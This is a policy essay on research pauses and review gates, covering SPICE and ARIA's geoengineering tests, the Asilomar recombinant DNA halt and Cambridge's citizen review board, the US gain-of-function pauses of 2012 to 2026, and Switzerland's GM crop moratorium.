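On one reading, the gate worked because it brought out questions that a safety check would have missed. The balloon's only use was to help engineers design a system for spraying the stratosphere, so a panel that considered only the safety of pumping water would have ignored the purpose of the test. There was also evidence that the public wanted answers to these questions. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier series of discussions in which groups of about 30 people, in several parts of Britain, considered nine geoengineering technologies. They cared most about whether anyone could control and reverse a technology, and whether the regulations were adequate.

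On the other reading, the gate stopped a harmless experiment because of what the experiment symbolised. The best evidence for this comes from the gate's own consultation. Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011), in *Public engagement on geoengineering research*, reported on workshops they had run at the research councils' request to inform the SPICE decision. Pidgeon and colleagues later reported that almost all the participants were willing to let the field trial proceed, though very few were comfortable with using stratospheric particles. The groups were too small to represent the whole country, but participants who had time to think about the trial distinguished it from the technology itself.

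Watson also complained that the team, which had submitted to a review, faced constant scrutiny, while others, such as the Russian scientist Yuri Izrael, had already run field trials without any governance. Future teams may be less willing to disclose their plans if doing so leads to the loss of an experiment.

The review questions seem to have been right, but the process seems to have ended badly. A reviewer can judge whether a test is safe enough or legal much more easily than whether a team has thought enough about the future of the climate, and nobody published a standard for the latter. The criteria were achievable, since they required only descriptions, plans and ways of listening. But no plan could satisfy someone who believed that any such research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Herzog and Parson call this a principled conflict, and a stage gate cannot settle one. If the funders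 thought the test should wait for international rules, they should have said so at the start, and everyone would have recognised the delay as a moratorium.

The loss was modest because the team did without only some data on how a hose moves in the wind. The same treatment would be much harder to defend for a test that could answer an urgent question.

### ARIA's review of outdoor experiments

Britain is now trying again with a larger programme, Exploring Climate Cooling. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, is spending £56.8 million on it and announced the research teams in May 2025. The programme includes five outdoor experiments, and each must pass a stage gate much like the one for SPICE.

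Every experiment must first meet technical limits: its effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible, and it must not release toxic materials. ARIA then pays the team to consult people near the site and design the experiment with them, but withholds the money for the experiment itself. An Oversight Committee of outside experts reviews the plans and advises ARIA's chief executive, who decides whether the experiment goes ahead. ARIA's *Programme oversight and governance* (2025) lists the committee's criteria, which overlap heavily with the 2011 criteria.

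| Question | SPICE panel | ARIA's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Is the test safe? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it comply with the law? | Yes | Left to a separate legal assessment |
| Does the team explain its purpose clearly? | Yes | A principle of the programme, not a separate criterion |
| What could the research lead to? | Yes | Yes |
| What do other people think? | The public and stakeholders | Mainly local people and key stakeholders |
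| Is the knowledge worth an outdoor test? | Not among the criteria | Yes |

The resemblance reflects the committee's membership. Jack Stilgoe, who was lead author on the 2013 paper, is a member, and co-chair Piers Forster led another geoengineering project that came out of the same sandpit as SPICE.

ARIA has also corrected several of the faults of 2011. Its teams knew about the gate when they applied and have money for engagement from the start. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* says every team has signed a binding pledge to publish its data and to let other researchers use its patents without paying royalties. Such a pledge would have removed some of the suspicion around SPICE, though not the problem of undisclosed patent applications. ARIA still publishes expected dates before approval, but words them as conditional.

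ARIA's Oversight Committee has limited power. In *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025), its members wrote, "We are advisory," and added that they could not prevent or withdraw funding. Under the rules of August 2025, they can refuse a plan the first time a team submits it, which forces the team to revise it. If they are still dissatisfied after that, they can only recommend refusal. Their main protection is that ARIA has to publish their advice and explain any departure from it, and that members may criticise the decision in public.

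The first experiment reached the review stage in late 2025. Two groups wanted to pump seawater onto Arctic ice in northern Canada, where it would freeze and thicken the ice. In September the team had already moved its site to avoid places where seals give birth, on the advice of local Elders and hunters, according to ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASI)*. Reviewers working only from documents in London could easily have missed these places.

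ARIA's Oversight Committee (2025) recommended approval on 9 December, on condition that ARIA confirm compliance with the law and that engagement continue. The tests were small, but the organisations running them openly hoped to work on a much larger scale. The committee wrote that this context, which had also troubled the SPICE panel in its own review, "cannot be ignored". It therefore urged ARIA to seek consent from the national and international bodies that represent Inuit, as well as from the two communities near the sites. It suggested that ARIA could consider postponing the tests if that consent had not come by the time they were due to start.

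ARIA's chief executive, Ilan Gur, approved the money nine days later. In ARIA's *Re-thickening Arctic Sea Ice (RASi) outdoor experiment series* (2025), he accepted both conditions and told his staff to use their "very best efforts" to consult the larger Inuit bodies before the experiment started. But he was satisfied with the consent of the two communities and treated wider consent as something to build over time. The experiment started in January 2026.

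So ARIA let a small test go ahead while the argument about its larger purpose continued, as most participants in the SPICE workshops had been willing to accept. The drawback is that this argument may never delay any experiment. Critics doubt ARIA's accountability more generally. ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, objects that the agency is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act and need not put its funding decisions through peer review. The exemption is not complete, because ARIA has answered a request under separate rules on environmental information, stating that only the Arctic experiment had begun.

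That experiment was a fairly easy case, since it continued earlier work in Canada and sprayed nothing into the sky. The tests that the public would see as most like the SPICE balloon are still to come. One team hopes to use electrodes on drones to charge a patch of British fog about the size of a football field in the winter of 2027. Another wants to spray seawater to brighten clouds off the British coast, in 2028 at the earliest. As of August 2026, ARIA had not confirmed a site for either test.

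## The halt on recombinant DNA research, 1974–1977

In July 1974, eleven American biologists, several of them leaders in the field, called for a halt to some genetic experiments. They had no power like that of SPICE's funder, which could stop the balloon test by withholding money, but other scientists still observed the halt until a conference ended it seven months later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called a second halt, and this time nine local residents, including a nurse and an engineer, reviewed the research.

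Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting a piece from one organism's DNA and joining it to DNA from another source. They often put the result into a bacterium, which copies the added genes each time it divides.

### The Berg letter

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, had already postponed part of one of his own experiments. In 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One step would have put the combined DNA into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg consulted other scientists before putting off that step. This account comes from *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson was director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of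 medical research, when it issued its rules on recombinant DNA research.

Joining DNA became much easier in 1972, when researchers in California discovered an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends where it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it will join. In June 1973 biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that colleagues had used the enzyme to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics. Those still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

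In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

- **Type 1** experiments made new plasmids, small pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria and can often pass between them. Scientists were to defer these if the plasmids might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. The request also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combinations existed in nature.
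- **Type 2** experiments joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself.

All other work could continue. The signatories asked colleagues to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They admitted that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that the halt would delay or even prevent some worthwhile experiments.

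"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter that proposed the pause, asked NIH to set up a committee to oversee tests of the hazards, find ways to keep the molecules from spreading and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. The condition for ending the pause was vague, since scientists were to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or someone had developed adequate ways to contain them. The meeting made this workable by giving everyone a date on which to decide whether to keep waiting.

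Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed". Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama even pledged to stop type 1 experiments he had already begun. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson was angry, partly because the version of the letter in *Nature* was missing a word, which made it seem to cover research he had been doing for years.

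It is plausible that every laboratory complied with the halt, although nobody could have checked them all. Scientists earn credit by publishing, and nobody could have published a deferred experiment without revealing that they had done it. The technique also had no practical applications yet, so no company lost sales by waiting.

### Three and a half days at Asilomar

The review meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people attended, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Berg made the final choice of guests. The organisers also admitted 16 journalists, who agreed to file no stories until the meeting ended.

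Three working groups brought proposals for controlling the research. On the second day James Watson, who had signed the letter, called for ending the halt without imposing the detailed restrictions one group wanted. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

Scientists still had very little evidence about the hazards. After the conference, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether added DNA would help them. The halt was partly responsible for this lack of evidence because, as Fredrickson points out, the answers would eventually have to come from the same experiments that people feared.

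The scientists agreed on a way to work without knowing how large the risks were. The biologist Sydney Brenner argued for "biological containment", which meant using bacteria and plasmids weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A group of researchers designed a safer carrier of DNA overnight. The organisers combined biological containment with physical barriers and made both stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk.

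| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes, if neither causes disease | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, and usually weakened bacteria |
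| High | Giving a very dangerous human pathogen resistance to another antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treatment of all waste and exhaust air |
| Too high for now | Copying toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous pathogens | Nobody should do the experiment |

Some of these precautions were very basic. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and researchers commonly drew cultures up a pipette by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

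Much of the research the letter had deferred could now resume. Scientists could put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria at the moderate containment level, but they still could not use toxin genes. Some permitted experiments had to wait until someone finished making the weakened bacteria they required. This was a much clearer exit condition than the letter's, and it gave researchers a reason to work on safety.

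On the last evening a panel of lawyers warned the scientists about lawsuits and government regulation. Fredrickson thinks this strengthened their resolve to reach an agreement, and the organisers spent the night writing one. The next morning Brenner proposed a vote on whether "the pause is over" and work should proceed with appropriate safeguards. An overwhelming majority agreed. The details caused far more trouble, and one man shouted that the organisers had "prostituted" his group's careful statement. When Berg called the final vote, only four or five people, including Watson, opposed the statement. Stanley Cohen, who had also signed the 1974 letter, objected that he could not support something without seeing its wording.

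NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time the following day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support. NIH (1976) issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976, after its committee debated three versions and a second committee heard from advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The guidelines were stricter than the statement. They set levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and separate levels of biological containment, and they barred some experiments for the time being.

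The halt lasted seven months because the interim rules were ready so soon. If scientists had waited for the final guidelines, it would have lasted almost two years. The Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that the first guidelines bound only NIH-supported research. Private companies could legally ignore them.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the construction in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). Few people came. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a weekly newspaper put their concerns on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had quarrelled with Harvard for years and once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park. He called public hearings,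 and the first happened to fall on the day NIH issued its guidelines.

At the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. *Current Opinion* (1976), an article by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, says the moratorium covered only experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The 1976 account is more likely to be right, since the group was complaining that the halt was too narrow. It argued that the supposedly safer experiments might pose a greater danger to residents if scientists had misjudged the risks, because those experiments had almost no physical barriers.

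Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed to the halt at the council's request. They had good reason to agree, because the city had broad powers over public health and could have tried to ban the research. The council later extended the halt for another three months. The halt probably had little effect on Harvard, which had not yet built the laboratory. City inspectors were still examining the recently completed building in October 1978, according to The Harvard Crimson (1978), the student newspaper.

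The council also created a review board and left the city manager, James Sullivan, to choose its members. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. One was a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members, where he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. The other was a board of scientists, which he rejected because scientists were the ones disagreeing and few of them were undecided.

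He therefore appointed nine residents. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, with a businessman and former mayor as vice-chair. The others were:

- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a structural engineer
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board of directors
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood committee
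- Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on environmental policy at Tufts University.

None of Sullivan's appointees did recombinant DNA research. But he did not entirely avoid people with prior opinions, since Scheffler describes one of them, Krimsky, as aligned with Science for the People.

Sullivan asked the board whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in Cambridge. Its members could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and safety committee reports. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They spoke of requiring proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met that standard if it were taken literally, since even the scientists at Asilomar did not believe the work was free of risk. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended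 that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

The council agreed on 7 February, seven months after it had called the halt. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every P3 experiment to use bacteria and plasmids that NIH had certified as weakened to a level called EK2. It banned experiments that NIH considered too hazardous for P3 and EK2. Laboratories had to train their staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to find out whether any had reached workers' intestines. Each institution's safety committee needed at least one member from the community, and a new city committee would review every proposal. The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules, and violators faced fines of $200 a day.

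Vellucci had proposed to ban all recombinant DNA research. Dalton reported at the time, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that Vellucci voted for the ordinance only after his proposal failed, and that he filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The ordinance passed 9–0.

The board did no experiments and changed NIH's rules only slightly, but the council, which had split 5–4 over a temporary halt, unanimously accepted permanent rules. "The review board did a very important and highly successful job educating itself," the biologist George Wald, a critic of the research, told The Harvard Crimson. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. Residents with no training in genetics could evidently review a technical question if they had several months and access to experts on both sides.

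### What the reviews left out

Members of Science for the People had sent an open letter to the Asilomar conference, arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate this technology wisely alone. They wanted the halt to continue until the public had ways to take part. The participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Scholars have since made similar criticisms, and Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that they have long regarded Asilomar as insular. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, thought it lacked ecologists.

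Deliberate misuse also got little attention in either review. Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, argues that Meselson would have given the participants a better understanding of that threat. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, complained that the debate in Cambridge also neglected misuse, as almost everyone there worried about accidents. The Cambridge board also declared the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering outside its remit. So although ordinary residents took part in the Cambridge review, they considered mostly the same question as the scientists at Asilomar.

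The best argument for such a narrow agenda is that it made agreement possible. The scientists at Asilomar barely managed to settle which experiments needed which precautions before lunch on the last day. If they had also debated whether governments should be allowed to build weapons with the technique, or whether people should alter genes at all, they would probably have gone home without any rules. In Cambridge, too, some opponents believed that moving genes between species broke God's law, and evidence about laboratory safety could not resolve that disagreement. By asking his board only about public health, Sullivan gave its nine very different members a question they could agree on.

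This argument seems right about the decisions the scientists and the board had to make, but someone should still have been responsible for the other questions. The Asilomar organisers proposed annual workshops to reassess the hazards as knowledge improved. They could have proposed a separate meeting on misuse at the same time, with experts on weapons and arms control, without delaying the vote. The Asilomar agreement also did not satisfy people who had not been there. By Fredrickson's account, another five years of recriminations and anxiety followed.

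### How NIH relaxed the rules

The scientists at Asilomar had expected to start with strict rules and revise them. In 1977, participants at a conference in Falmouth concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that an overflow crowd attended a meeting at NIH that December to consider relaxing the guidelines. The first substantial relaxation came at the end of 1978.

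Expensive, permanent buildings are a poor way to meet rules that are likely to change soon. Harvard had just spent more than two years on its new laboratory, and the proposed changes would lower the requirements so much that the student newspaper wondered if the effort had been in vain.

If NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, Cambridge's committee had to approve the change before it applied to laboratories in the city. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still bans, in wording from 1993, work that needs the highest level of containment.

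The feared disasters did not happen, and *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) still described the risks as hypothetical. This does not show that the halt was a mistake. Fredrickson insists that it is unfair to judge Asilomar by what scientists learned later, since nobody in 1974 could rule out the hazards. The better test is whether scientists dropped precautions once evidence showed they were unnecessary, and NIH had begun to do so by the end of 1978.

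### Asilomar as a model

Scientists and commentators have repeatedly cited Asilomar as a model for governing gene editing, and open letters about AI have cited it too. Historians publishing around the conference's fiftieth anniversary in 2025 were more cautious about the precedent. Cobb thinks the notable absences raise doubts about how representative the conference was. Scheffler argues that other historians have paid too much attention to the national debate and too little to places such as Cambridge.

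By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. Scheffler thinks the rules helped because they gave investors and companies a predictable way to deal with worried neighbours. In June 1982 a technician at the Cambridge company Biogen poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen was negotiating with the city at the time for a plant that would grow bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale, and its president took water samples from nearby sewers. A company in a town without rules would have had to negotiate its response with no existing rules to work from.

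Cambridge's biotechnology cluster shows that strict local rules did not drive the industry away, although opponents of such rules usually predict that they will. It is weaker evidence that the rules attracted companies, since Harvard and MIT would have drawn many of them there anyway.

Most of the scientists who took part in the 1974 halt worked in universities or public institutes, and in the United States NIH paid for much of their research. They wanted to publish their results and had no products to sell. Scheffler estimates that commercial uses soon made up at least 95% of all work with recombinant DNA. A voluntary halt in 1984 would have depended on companies like Biogen, which had investors to satisfy and no NIH grants to lose.

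## The pauses in research on dangerous viruses, 2012 to today

Since 2012, some research on dangerous viruses has stopped three times. Influenza researchers called the first halt themselves, and the US government imposed the other two by withholding grants. The first lasted about a year, though its planners expected to need 60 days. The second lasted more than three years, though its planners expected to need less than one. The third, which its planners expected to take 120 days, began in May 2025 and was still in force in early October 2026.

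All three concerned "gain-of-function" research. An FAQ from the U.S. Government (2014) defines this as any modification of a biological agent that gives it new or enhanced activity, which covers a lot of ordinary biology. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers do them to learn how a virus might evolve and help design vaccines and treatments before an outbreak. But an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, and someone could misuse the results. Nobody can withdraw a contagious virus once it is spreading, so the case for review beforehand is much stronger than it was for the SPICE balloon.

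### The researchers' pause of 2012

In late 2011 two teams were waiting to publish papers on H5N1 bird flu viruses that they had made transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands led one team, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the Universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo led the other. On 20 January 2012 they and other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work leading to such viruses. The pause also covered experiments with the viruses they had already made, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012).

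Fouchier and Kawaoka had promoted the idea with Paul Keim, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a report by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Keim chaired the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government. Grady (2012), in *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, could find only one American precedent in biomedical research, the halt on recombinant DNA work in the 1970s.

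The 39 signatories insisted that their laboratories were safe. They wrote, in a letter quoted by The Independent, that they were pausing because governments and organisations "need time to find the best solutions" to the issues the work raised. So the pause was for discussion and preparation, rather than for the signatories to settle whether their laboratories were safe.

The 60 days ran out on 20 March, but the pause continued. In October the two team leaders and a colleague published *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, 2012). They pointed out that some governments had adopted new oversight policies, while others had decided not to. Experts had also reviewed the safety precautions. A Dutch commission had told its government that the conditions in Fouchier's original permit were still appropriate. Canada's public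 health agency had concluded in January that viruses of this kind required the highest level of containment, stricter than the Dutch conditions, if they could spread efficiently between people.

Two competent bodies had therefore answered the same question differently, and more waiting was unlikely to make them agree. The researchers resumed work about a year after stopping, with the disagreement unresolved. In their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they endorsed the lower biosafety level with extra precautions and accepted that some countries might require the higher one.

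The letter said that the pause had achieved its aims. It also argued that the benefits of the work outweighed the risks, because an H5N1 virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway. That possibility is a good reason to prepare for such a virus, but making one in a laboratory is a good way to prepare only if the experiments lead to warnings or vaccines that safer research could not provide. In 2012, the researchers who wanted to do the experiments were the ones who judged whether they would.

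Some scientists worried that so much discussion would delay research. Anthony Fauci, who then ran the US institute that funds research on infectious diseases, wrote in November 2012 that dialogue could "delay or even immobilize the conduct of certain important experiments". Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, accuses him of casting critics as enemies of public health. This seems unfair, since Fauci also wrote that supporters of the research had a responsibility to address people's concerns. Wain-Hobson's complaint that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits before the controversy began is more convincing.

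### The funding pause of 2014

Two years later, the US government promised to make that comparison. On 17 October 2014, after several safety incidents at American laboratories, it paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible between mammals through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). The government also asked researchers who already had public or private funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

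The announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, called it "really excellent news". The announcement did not specify how many projects the pause would affect.

It was otherwise a more careful design than the one of 2012. Scientists could go on studying and testing viruses found in nature, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government also set out the work that would fill the time, which it called a "deliberative process":

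- NSABB would evaluate the risks and benefits and draft recommendations.
- The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, would hold a scientific conference to discuss the draft.
- NSABB would then deliver its final recommendations, and the government would write a policy and declare the pause over.

The government allowed six months for the two panels and three months for the policy. NSABB planned to start within a week. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) gave 2015 as the expected end of the process.

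NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, 38 months after it began. Earlier that year, the White House had issued guidance asking departments to develop their own ways of reviewing this research. The moratorium led to a stage gate, an extra review before NIH funded any grant to make such viruses more dangerous, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

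This is a real achievement, and the main one supporters of the pause can point to. Under the 2014 plan, the pause was to lead to a policy, and it did. It is less clear that the government carried out the assessment it had promised in its announcement, which was to weigh the risks of the experiments against their benefits and compare them with potentially safer approaches. According to Wain-Hobson, the analysis that officials commissioned dealt mainly with biological risks and never weighed them against the benefits. He is a committed opponent of the research, but such an imbalance would not be surprising. Analysts can use past records to estimate how often laboratories have accidents, but the value of studying a virus that may never appear in nature is largely guesswork.

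A review stage is also useful only if risky projects reach it. The extra review applied to grants that proposed making a virus more dangerous, so a project could have missed it if its scientists did not expect that result or did not describe it that way.

### The order of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). In it, he accused the previous administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with insufficient oversight. The order called for an immediate end to federal funding for such research and gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 120 days to revise or replace the existing policy.

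That policy dated from 2024 and was due to take effect the next day. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that institutions with federal funding had already prepared to follow it.

NIH announced its first steps on 7 May in *Implementation Update* (2025) and stopped accepting new applications for the research. In June it said it would terminate some projects and suspend the others at least until the new policy was in place. It also told everyone it funded to check their current work for anything that met the definition. Unlike in 2014, NIH would not consider requests for exceptions.

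The 120 days ended on 2 September 2025 without a new policy. In May 2026, a University of Minnesota page, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, still described the policy as expected. OSTP approved it on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

Even then, the suspension continued. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it lasts until the funding agencies have issued their own guidance and a new review board exists. The agencies have 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the board. For the guidance, one passage of the policy allows 120 days, until 17 November, and another allows 180, until 16 January 2027. NIH is working to the earlier date, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In early September, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the research as paused.

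### What replaces the suspension

The 2026 policy lets some of the research resume under limits and bans federal funding for the rest, which remains legal.

Agencies may not fund "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The policy defines this as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy creates a stage gate for "potential" dangerous research, which merely could lead to one of these outcomes. The researcher and a committee at their institution must assess the risks and benefits and plan how to prevent the dangerous result. The national board then makes a recommendation to the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable. An expedited review for emergencies or national security should take no more than 30 days.

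The policy also contains a triggered pause. If an approved project unexpectedly begins to look like the prohibited kind, the lead researcher must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours.

This combination makes sense because nobody can predict every result of an experiment. The new board can also look for projects that scientists fail to refer to it. Every applicant must declare in writing whether the research falls under the policy, and each year the board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that research falls outside it.

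Scientists disagree more about which research the government has chosen to stop. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several kinds of research so broadly that stopping them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safer facilities and training. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that other infectious disease experts share the concern about preparedness. Wain-Hobson, by contrast, welcomed the ban. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he also praised the review of borderline cases, because no list could cover everything researchers might do.

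The policy's wording troubles people on both sides. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the wording will make the rules harder to follow, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ). The federal health preparedness office (ASPR) describes the policy as "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

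They seem to be right. The policy bars federal money for research with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome but allows it, after review, for research with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one. It puts no numbers on either phrase. A researcher who misjudges which one applies may lose federal funding for up to five years, so cautious researchers will probably avoid some work that the board would have approved.

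The policy also cannot ban privately funded research, a gap it shares with the first recombinant DNA guidelines. Institutions that take federal money must report such work, but those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The U.S. Government acknowledges that a complete ban would need a new law.

### Why the pauses overran

| Pause | Time planned | What had to happen before work resumed | Time taken |
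|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, 2012 | 60 days | The researchers decide that the discussions have achieved their aims | About a year |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Less than a year | The government adopts a policy | 38 months |
| Suspension, 2025 | 120 days for the policy | The government adopts a policy, agencies issue guidance and a review board exists | 17 months by October 2026, and not over |

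Delays are common in government, but the design of the two federal pauses made long delays likely. Each pause could end only when officials produced a document, and they faced no penalty for producing it late. In 2014 the timetable was only an estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* noted that the moratorium, as written, would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy. The 2025 order set a deadline, but the suspension continued when OSTP missed it. The FDA, by contrast, had fees at stake when it reviewed drugs.

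The delay hurt researchers, who could not finish the policy themselves. Some critics of the research had little reason to hurry the officials. Wain-Hobson, for example, wanted the most dangerous experiments to stop permanently, and a late policy bothered him mainly because it delayed a formal ban.

The number of steps added to the delay. In 2014 two panels had to finish before the government could write its policy, and departments then had to work out how to apply it. The 2026 policy also requires institutions to set up their own review committees, by 16 January 2027, before they can send potentially dangerous proposals to an agency. If an institution moves faster and the board receives a suspended project's papers on 17 November 2026, but takes its full 90 days, the project will wait until mid-February 2027, about 21 months after the order.

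An expiry date would have given officials a strong reason to finish the new rules. But if they had still been late, the experiments would have resumed without them. It is more reasonable for research that could start a pandemic to stay stopped until someone has reviewed it.

A better solution is to prepare interim rules, as the scientists at Asilomar did. In May 2025 the government could have used the 2024 policy, which was complete and which institutions were ready to follow. The order could have required agencies to review suspended projects one by one under that policy if OSTP missed the deadline, with extra conditions where the administration thought it too lax. Researchers would then have had a way to restart the safer projects in September 2025, and the most dangerous ones could have stayed suspended.

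The new review board could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Its 90-day limit applies only "to the extent practicable", and agencies cannot fund a potentially dangerous project until the board makes its recommendation. If the board falls behind, as the EPA has with new chemicals, these projects will be delayed.

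## Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops

Switzerland has banned commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops since November 2005, when voters approved a five-year moratorium. Unlike the American pauses in virus research, the moratorium had a fixed expiry date. The government funded a research programme to make use of the five years. The programme found no risks specific to GM plants, but Parliament has extended the moratorium five times, most recently until the end of 2030.

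### The vote of 2005

In the early 2000s Parliament wrote a new law on gene technology and rejected several proposals to include a moratorium. A committee of farmers, environmentalists and consumer advocates then launched a popular initiative for one. Swiss citizens can use such initiatives to put a constitutional amendment to a national vote. The government opposed the initiative, and the lower house split evenly before its president cast the deciding vote against it (Menzi 2010, *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*, "a pause for thought on GM products"). On 27 November 2005, 55.7% of voters and a majority in every canton approved the initiative.

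The official text, the Bundeskanzlei's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2006), banned the import and sale of GM seeds and living plants for use in farming, horticulture or forestry, and of GM animals meant for producing food. Scientists could still plant GM crops in field trials, and companies could still apply to sell GM food and animal feed. The authorities have so far authorised one GM strain of soya and three of maize, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the federal expert committee on biosafety (SECB).

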